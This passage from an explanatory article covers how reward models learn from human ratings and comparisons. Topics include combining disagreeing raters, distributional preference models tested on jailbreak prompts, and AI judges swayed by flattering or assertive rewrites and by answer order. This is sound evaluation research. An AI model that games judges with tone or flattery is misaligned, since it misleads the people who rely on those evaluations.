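It would be safer to base the weights on pairs with a clear answer, where one schedule is better on both waiting and promises. A rater who gets these right but wavers between J and S may understand that choice better than the other raters do.

### Separate models for groups and individuals

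A developer can train a separate model for each group of raters instead of letting one group outvote another. Ali and colleagues did this with equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

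These differences were reliable but smaller than the 0.084 gap in toxicity between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.33 to 0.44 out of 1. A model for women or conservatives therefore still averages many conflicting views. The hospital would probably do better to group raters by how they weigh waiting against promises.

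Researchers can also fit several reward models without assigning anyone to a group. Halpern and colleagues describe one approach in which each reward model has a consistent ranking, and the models together reproduce the share of raters who prefer each option. In the earlier example, one model would rank the schedules A, B, C with a weight of 60%, and another would rank them B, C, A with a weight of 40%.

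Zhang and colleagues went further and tried to predict individuals' choices. They gave 18 AI models information from a questionnaire about each person's background, personality and trust in robots. One model's score for matching people's choices rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100. The gain would be smaller for new people, because the researchers picked whichever questionnaire information worked best for each person and model. They had also chosen the ten participants from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most.

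Personal models suit a chatbot better than a hospital, because a chatbot can give different people different answers while a hospital has to run one schedule. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think.

### Predicting the spread of answers

A model can also keep disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each option instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, each option has an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and the chance that A beats B is

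Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If A divides raters and its standard deviation is 3, it wins only 62% of the time.

The researchers tested the idea on data in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They removed the record of which criterion each rater had used, then checked how often the reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

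| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by another. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, since the model preferred harmful answers more often when the researchers used its average score. If a hospital also judged answers by the low end, the raters who objected most strongly would have a lot of power.

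This is also a favourable test, because the raters had answered two different questions. Disagreement about J and S may be harder to detect. The formula treats the scores of two options as independent, so it can't represent that the raters who dislike A are the same ones who prefer C to A. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues that a range of scores doesn't show why raters disagree. It proposes first identifying the context, such as the criterion a rater used, and then choosing how to combine the answers.

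Training an ordinary reward model on every rater's answers isn't enough to make its scores reflect disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores of two responses should differ by about 0.4 points if raters split 60–40 between them, and by about 2.9 if they split 95–5. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps whether raters disagreed or agreed, even after training on all their labels. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead trains language models directly to match the recorded distribution of people's answers to each question. Even a perfect match doesn't determine which answer to give when only one is possible.

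### Average, vote or keep apart

The best argument for averaging is that it can account for how much each person stands to gain or lose. If a method ignores this, a small convenience for most students can outweigh a few students' chance of affording college. But averaging requires scores that mean the same thing for different people, and it rewards exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

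Voting between two options avoids both problems. Each person counts once, nobody has to compare one rater's 7 with another's, and nobody gains by misreporting which option they prefer. But a majority with only a slight preference can still impose a serious loss on a minority. Borda count is a compromise that tends to favour widely acceptable options, such as B in the three-schedule example, though critics say it rewards blandness.

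Some argue for keeping raters' priorities separate because a combined answer can misrepresent everyone. If half the raters give a schedule a 1 and half give it a 7, the average is 4, which no rater thinks it deserves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people disagree about values deeply and persistently, and that even methods meant to respect this disagreement usually end up combining preferences into a single choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that several answers to the same question may be acceptable, and that a single winning label hides this. Keeping answers separate works well when people can have different results, but when they must share one, it only postpones the problem of combining their answers.

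Some people don't think adding up preferences is the right goal. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for it instead. Negotiation lets them give reasons and make trades, though someone still has to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree.

People who agree to count gains and losses may still disagree about how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the two groups' values gives 4 for the equal option and 3 for the unequal one, so someone who cares about equality could use the product instead of the average. One comparison per rater isn't enough to show which option the product favours, but two are enough under certain assumptions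 about how people choose, provided the hospital records which answers came from the same person.

The hospital should therefore keep every rater's original answers, with an anonymous code for each person, and see which schedule wins under each rule. If J wins by average, majority and Borda count, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the winner depends on the rule, more data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement, and the hospital will have to decide whether a strong objection from a few people should outweigh a mild preference among many.

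## Training and testing AI systems on ratings and comparisons

The hospital needs a loss to train a reward model on its raters' answers. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit those answers, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss for ratings differs from the loss for comparisons, so the format affects what the model can learn.

### Turning an answer into a loss

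For ratings, developers can use the squared difference between the model's score and the rater's as the loss. The hospital rater's separate score for J gave a label of about 0.33. If the model gives J 0.6, the loss is (0.6 − 0.33)², or about 0.07, and if it gives J 0.4, the loss is about 0.004. Reducing this loss trains the model to predict how good each schedule is on the raters' scale.

For comparisons, the usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

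loss = −ln(σ(d))

Here d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and σ(d) is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. If she chose J and the model scores J and S equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if J leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if S leads by 2.

Adding 10 points to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading them as absolute measures of value. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained some reward models on ratings and others on comparisons. Scores from the models trained on ratings typically stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, while scores from one trained on comparisons ran from −33.5 to 2.7. If the hospital wants to reject every schedule below some standard,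 it needs ratings, at least to anchor the scores learned from comparisons.

In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), someone asks two language models who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The comparison label records only that the second answer is better, so it would be the same if the first answer had been correct but slightly less helpful.

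### Ties and strength of preference

A model can learn from two equal ratings because they give it equal targets. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied comparisons, but a developer could instead count a tie as half a win for each option. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, so the model learns to give the options similar scores.

The basic comparison loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how much better the winner was and tested two losses that use the answer. They set m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes two scores apart when the winner already leads by 2 points.

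| Loss | Formula | Push if "slightly better" | Push if "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −ln(σ(d)) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | −ln(σ(d − m)) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | −m × ln(σ(d)) | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores until the winner leads by well over m points. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

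The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score a good answer above a worse one. The regular and margin losses both gave 91.5 out of 100, the scaled loss gave 92.7, and training on helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss gave 93.7. With about 3,000 tasks, chance can easily move a score by a point, so the gap between 92.7 and 93.0 is too small to show which method is better. The rise from 91.5 to 93.7 is more convincing, although it comes from one dataset and one starting model.

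It's less clear that strength of preference improves the final language model. When Wang and colleagues trained language models directly on the comparisons, the three losses gave almost identical results on Arena-Hard (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9). The training algorithm mattered much more. With the same reward model, one algorithm scored 58.6 and another 85.0.

Developers who didn't ask people how strongly they preferred an answer may not be able to infer it from how quickly people chose. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested response time, stated strength and agreement between raters as signals of preference strength, and response time worked poorly. However, the annotators also had to explain their choices, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength. Agreement is also different from strength, since everyone may slightly prefer the same answer.

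### The 500 pairs in full

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that developers have long since surpassed. The table shows people's judgements as percentages of those pairs.

| Order implied by the ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
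| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The 40.6% match is the sum of the table's diagonal. The other figures in this paragraph come from a reanalysis of the table and are not reported by Bansal and colleagues. Both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of those pairs. Kappa is about 0.11 for the whole table and about 0.32 for the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

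Some features of the study probably affected the number of ties. The tie button in the comparison task carried an instruction to use it sparingly, and the rating task had no such warning. The researchers also pooled three people's judgements. When they measured agreement, they rounded average ratings to whole numbers. If they did the same when counting ties, ratings of 4, 5 and 5 for one answer and 5, 5 and 6 for the other would count as a tie.

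The low kappa can't show how much of the disagreement the format caused, because each format had different raters and there was no retest baseline. The formats also tended to conflict on pairs with closer ratings. When both formats produced a winner, the two ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the winners matched and 1.28 if they didn't.

People's explanations suggest that format had some effect. In one task, the language model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people using the word "peeling". Both answers broke the rules. People who rated the answers separately checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second. One of them said it made the task into a riddle, while the first answer was boring. With only three people in each group, the difference could still be due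 to the people rather than the format.

### Training in one format and testing in the other

Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the choice of format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on about 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its roughly 46,500 comparisons, leaving out ties. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, with a tie counting as half a win.

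The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

| Training data | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons seems much better when people compare answers and slightly worse when they rate them. The 0.7-point difference in the last column is far too small to be meaningful with 553 instructions, and the 5.9-point difference in the other column is only borderline significant if the two results are independent. The human results therefore give some evidence that training on comparisons helps in a comparison test, but no real evidence that training on ratings helps in a rating test.

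The evidence for an advantage in both directions comes more from tests in which GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. With a different kind of reward model, when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, the system trained on ratings had a win rate of 47.7% against DaVinci-003, compared with 42.0% for the system trained on comparisons. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the answers, the system trained on comparisons had the higher win rate, 47.3% to 43.9%. The pattern remained when the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons so that both reward models used the same loss, so the advantage seems to come from the judgements rather than the loss. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training data and judged the results, so biases in its judgements could have contributed to the advantage. When the researchers used the selected answers to retrain Alpaca, the differences shrank to about 1 percentage point.

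The hospital example shows why a test can favour a model trained on the same kind of judgement. A reward model trained on separate scores learns to favour schedules like S, and new raters who also score schedules separately will tend to approve of its picks. A model trained on comparisons learns to favour schedules like J, which do well when new raters compare schedules. Raters in each test weight the schedules' features the way one of the models learned to, so neither test can show which schedule is better for patients.

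The Nvidia results show that this advantage isn't inevitable. RewardBench is a comparison test, yet the model trained on ratings did about as well as the best one trained from scratch on comparisons. This is probably because Nvidia's annotators saw both answers while rating them, and then stated a preference. The difference between the two ratings closely tracked the preference (r = 0.90). That correlation probably overstates how well the formats agree, because the annotators had just given their ratings and the researchers had removed outlying preferences. Even so, annotators preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

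### Whether people's formats still disagree

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking errors. The researchers turned the marked errors into scores. This design can separate the effect of what people see from the effect of how they answer, because the first two methods differ only in what the translators saw and the last two differ only in how they answered.

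| Settings compared | What changed | Same order, Chinese to English | Same order, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors alone and errors side by side | What the translators saw | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Errors side by side and a choice | How they answered | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Errors alone and a choice | Both | 56.8% | 54.0% |

Changing both reduced agreement more than changing either one, which suggests that each has some effect. But the study has no retest baseline, and the researchers deliberately picked translation systems of similar quality, so many pairs must have been close. They also collected the separate judgements in 2023, for another purpose, and the rest in 2024, so some of the translators' standards may have changed in between.

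Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, they marked it identically 67% of the time if they saw the translations together and 24% of the time if they saw them separately. The separate scores also produced the fewest ties, about 7% compared with 16–19% for direct choices, whereas Bansal and colleagues found more ties in ratings. Scores can create a difference where people see none if the scale is fine, or hide one they do see if it is coarse.

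The format hardly affected which system came out ahead on average. Nine of the ten pairs of systems finished in the same order in all three settings, and the other pair was too close to call when the translators chose directly. Disagreements about individual translations can cancel out in an average. The format may therefore matter less for finding out which of two systems is better than for training a reward model on the individual answers.

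These results suggest that people's judgements still depend on the format. But Song and colleagues didn't train a model on the judgements, so they can't tell us whether matching the training and test formats still gives an advantage.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, and these models' judgements also depend on whether they rate answers separately or compare them. When Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo about 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42.0% of them, close to the human figure. By my calculation from their table, the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.06.

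The ties mean something different here because the prompt didn't allow GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer "equal". Instead, the researchers recorded a tie whenever it changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers. The 47.1% of its comparisons recorded as ties therefore show sensitivity to order, not a judgement that the answers were equally good. GPT-4 did somewhat better in the same check, with a mismatch between formats of 50% compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

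Some of the conflict comes from coarse scales, which round scores and create ties. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, counting a tie in only one format as a conflict. They then had the model score on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, a judge that gives a 60% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5 would normally answer 4, but its average is 4.4. These changes, along with a new way of settling comparisons, cut the conflicts to 14.9%.

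Researchers disagree about whether AI judges are more accurate when they score answers separately or compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of the rankings implied by their scores. When two answers followed every formatting instruction equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

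One objection is that scores may stay stable under irrelevant changes only because they don't respond to small changes of any kind. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this with a test in which one answer broke the instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, while the accuracy of scores stayed steady. However, they tested only four open models from two families, and mostly on following instructions.

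Other studies favour comparisons. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), AI judges ordering texts by the values they expressed matched human labels 84.2% of the time when they ranked the texts and 77.4% when they rated them. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model for robots correlated better with human judgements when it compared (0.55) than when it scored (0.42). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested newer models as judges of translations. Side-by-side judging raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for ranking overall quality from 68.0 to 73.3 and GPT-5.4's from 67.0 to 68.3, but left Claude Opus 4.6's at 65.7. It also led the judges to flag fewer real errors and make fewer false claims of error.

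These findings can all be right. Comparing options helps a judge notice small differences, which is useful if the difference matters but harmful if it is only a confident tone. The hospital could check an AI judge by giving it some pairs of schedules that differ only in the tone of their descriptions and other pairs in which one schedule is clearly better.

The order of the options still affects newer judges to varying degrees. When researchers swapped the order of research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same preference in at least 89.0% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80.3% on those criteria, but in only 72–76% on significance and clarity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that such inconsistency occurs mostly in close pairs and doesn't indicate how accurately a judge ranks texts.

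Ties also explain much of the disagreement between people and AI judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people gave exactly the same answer only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners in just 10% of cases. AI judges and people chose opposite winners about as rarely. The two AI judges gave the same answer as each other 82% of the time, but that doesn't mean they are more accurate, since they may share biases.

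### What recent datasets record

Comparisons remain the most common training data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes current methods as relying mainly on people's pairwise judgements, even though ranking several answers at once gives more information. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), scores are particularly important for tasks that need an absolute standard, such as marking a student's work. Both papers describe published research, so they don't establish what the largest AI companies do with their private data.

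Some recent projects record more than which answer people prefer. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), between two and six people judged each pair of answers. They stated a preference, marked whether each answer leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and explained why. Developers can therefore tell when the preferred answer is still unacceptable. During training, a reward model scores each new answer against each of the others in its group, from −2 to 2, and averages the scores. An answer that scored 2, 1 and −1 against three others would get 0.67.

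Other projects still force a choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators had to pick one of two reports and give their main reason. They could also state how confident they were, and the researchers sent low-confidence pairs back for another judgement. This can catch mistakes, but if the two reports are about equally good, the second choice may be as arbitrary as the first.

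Nvidia's dataset shows how much disagreement researchers can remove before training. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed too much, and then dropped the 22% with an average near zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on the pairs they kept, but removing disagreements was bound to raise it, so the increase doesn't show that the annotators were more reliable.

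Researchers have also tried to get finer differences from written feedback. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had a judge describe what an answer lacked, then used software to score how similar the description was to the answer. These scores had fewer ties and larger gaps than ordinary ratings. Fewer ties give a model more pairs to learn from, but this is an improvement only if the new differences in score reflect real differences between the answers.

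### Building a dataset

The hospital should save each judgement as a separate record, with an anonymous rater code, the date, the exact question, the format, and every option on the screen in the order shown. Without the set of options, nobody can later tell whether J's score of 3 came from separate or joint evaluation. The hospital should leave the original answers unchanged, including ties and "I can't decide", and do any pooling or filtering on a copy.

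For an AI judge, the record should also include the model's version, the prompt and the judge's answer for each order of the options. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), about 24% to 45% of comparisons counted as ties because the judge's preference changed when the researchers swapped the options. If the hospital stores only "tie", it can't tell these cases from ones where the judge called the options equal.

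The hospital should repeat some questions for the same rater, to get the retest baseline that Bansal and colleagues lacked. It should also set aside schedules and raters for testing, and randomly assign the test questions to the two formats.

Researchers have shown that only some of these steps improve a trained model.

| Step | What it is for | Evidence that it improves a model |
|---|---|---|
| Store rater codes | Measuring consistency and weighting raters | Reliability weights helped in many of Huang and colleagues' tests, but not with every model |
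| Store the format, order and set shown | Finding out why answers differ | None shown |
| Repeat some questions | Separating format effects from noise | None shown |
| Keep ties | Preserving judgements that options are equal | None shown |
| Record strength of preference | Giving large differences more influence | Better reward-model scores at Nvidia, but no clear gain in the language models trained directly on the comparisons |
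| Train on ratings, then comparisons | Using what each format records | Better reward-model scores at Nvidia |
| Test in both formats | Finding gains that depend on the test | None expected, since it changes only the evaluation |

Adding comparisons to training can help even when the finished model will only give scores. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to build comparisons from items that already have individual labels, so a developer doesn't need to collect a second dataset. The drawback of the extra loss is that the model is trained toward two goals at once, but it helps if the comparisons make the criterion clearer.

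If the new model does better in both test formats, the hospital can be more confident that the improvement is real. If the model does better only in the format used for training, the hospital should look at the schedules on which the two tests give different results and check them against something other than raters' opinions, such as whether patients got worse while they waited.
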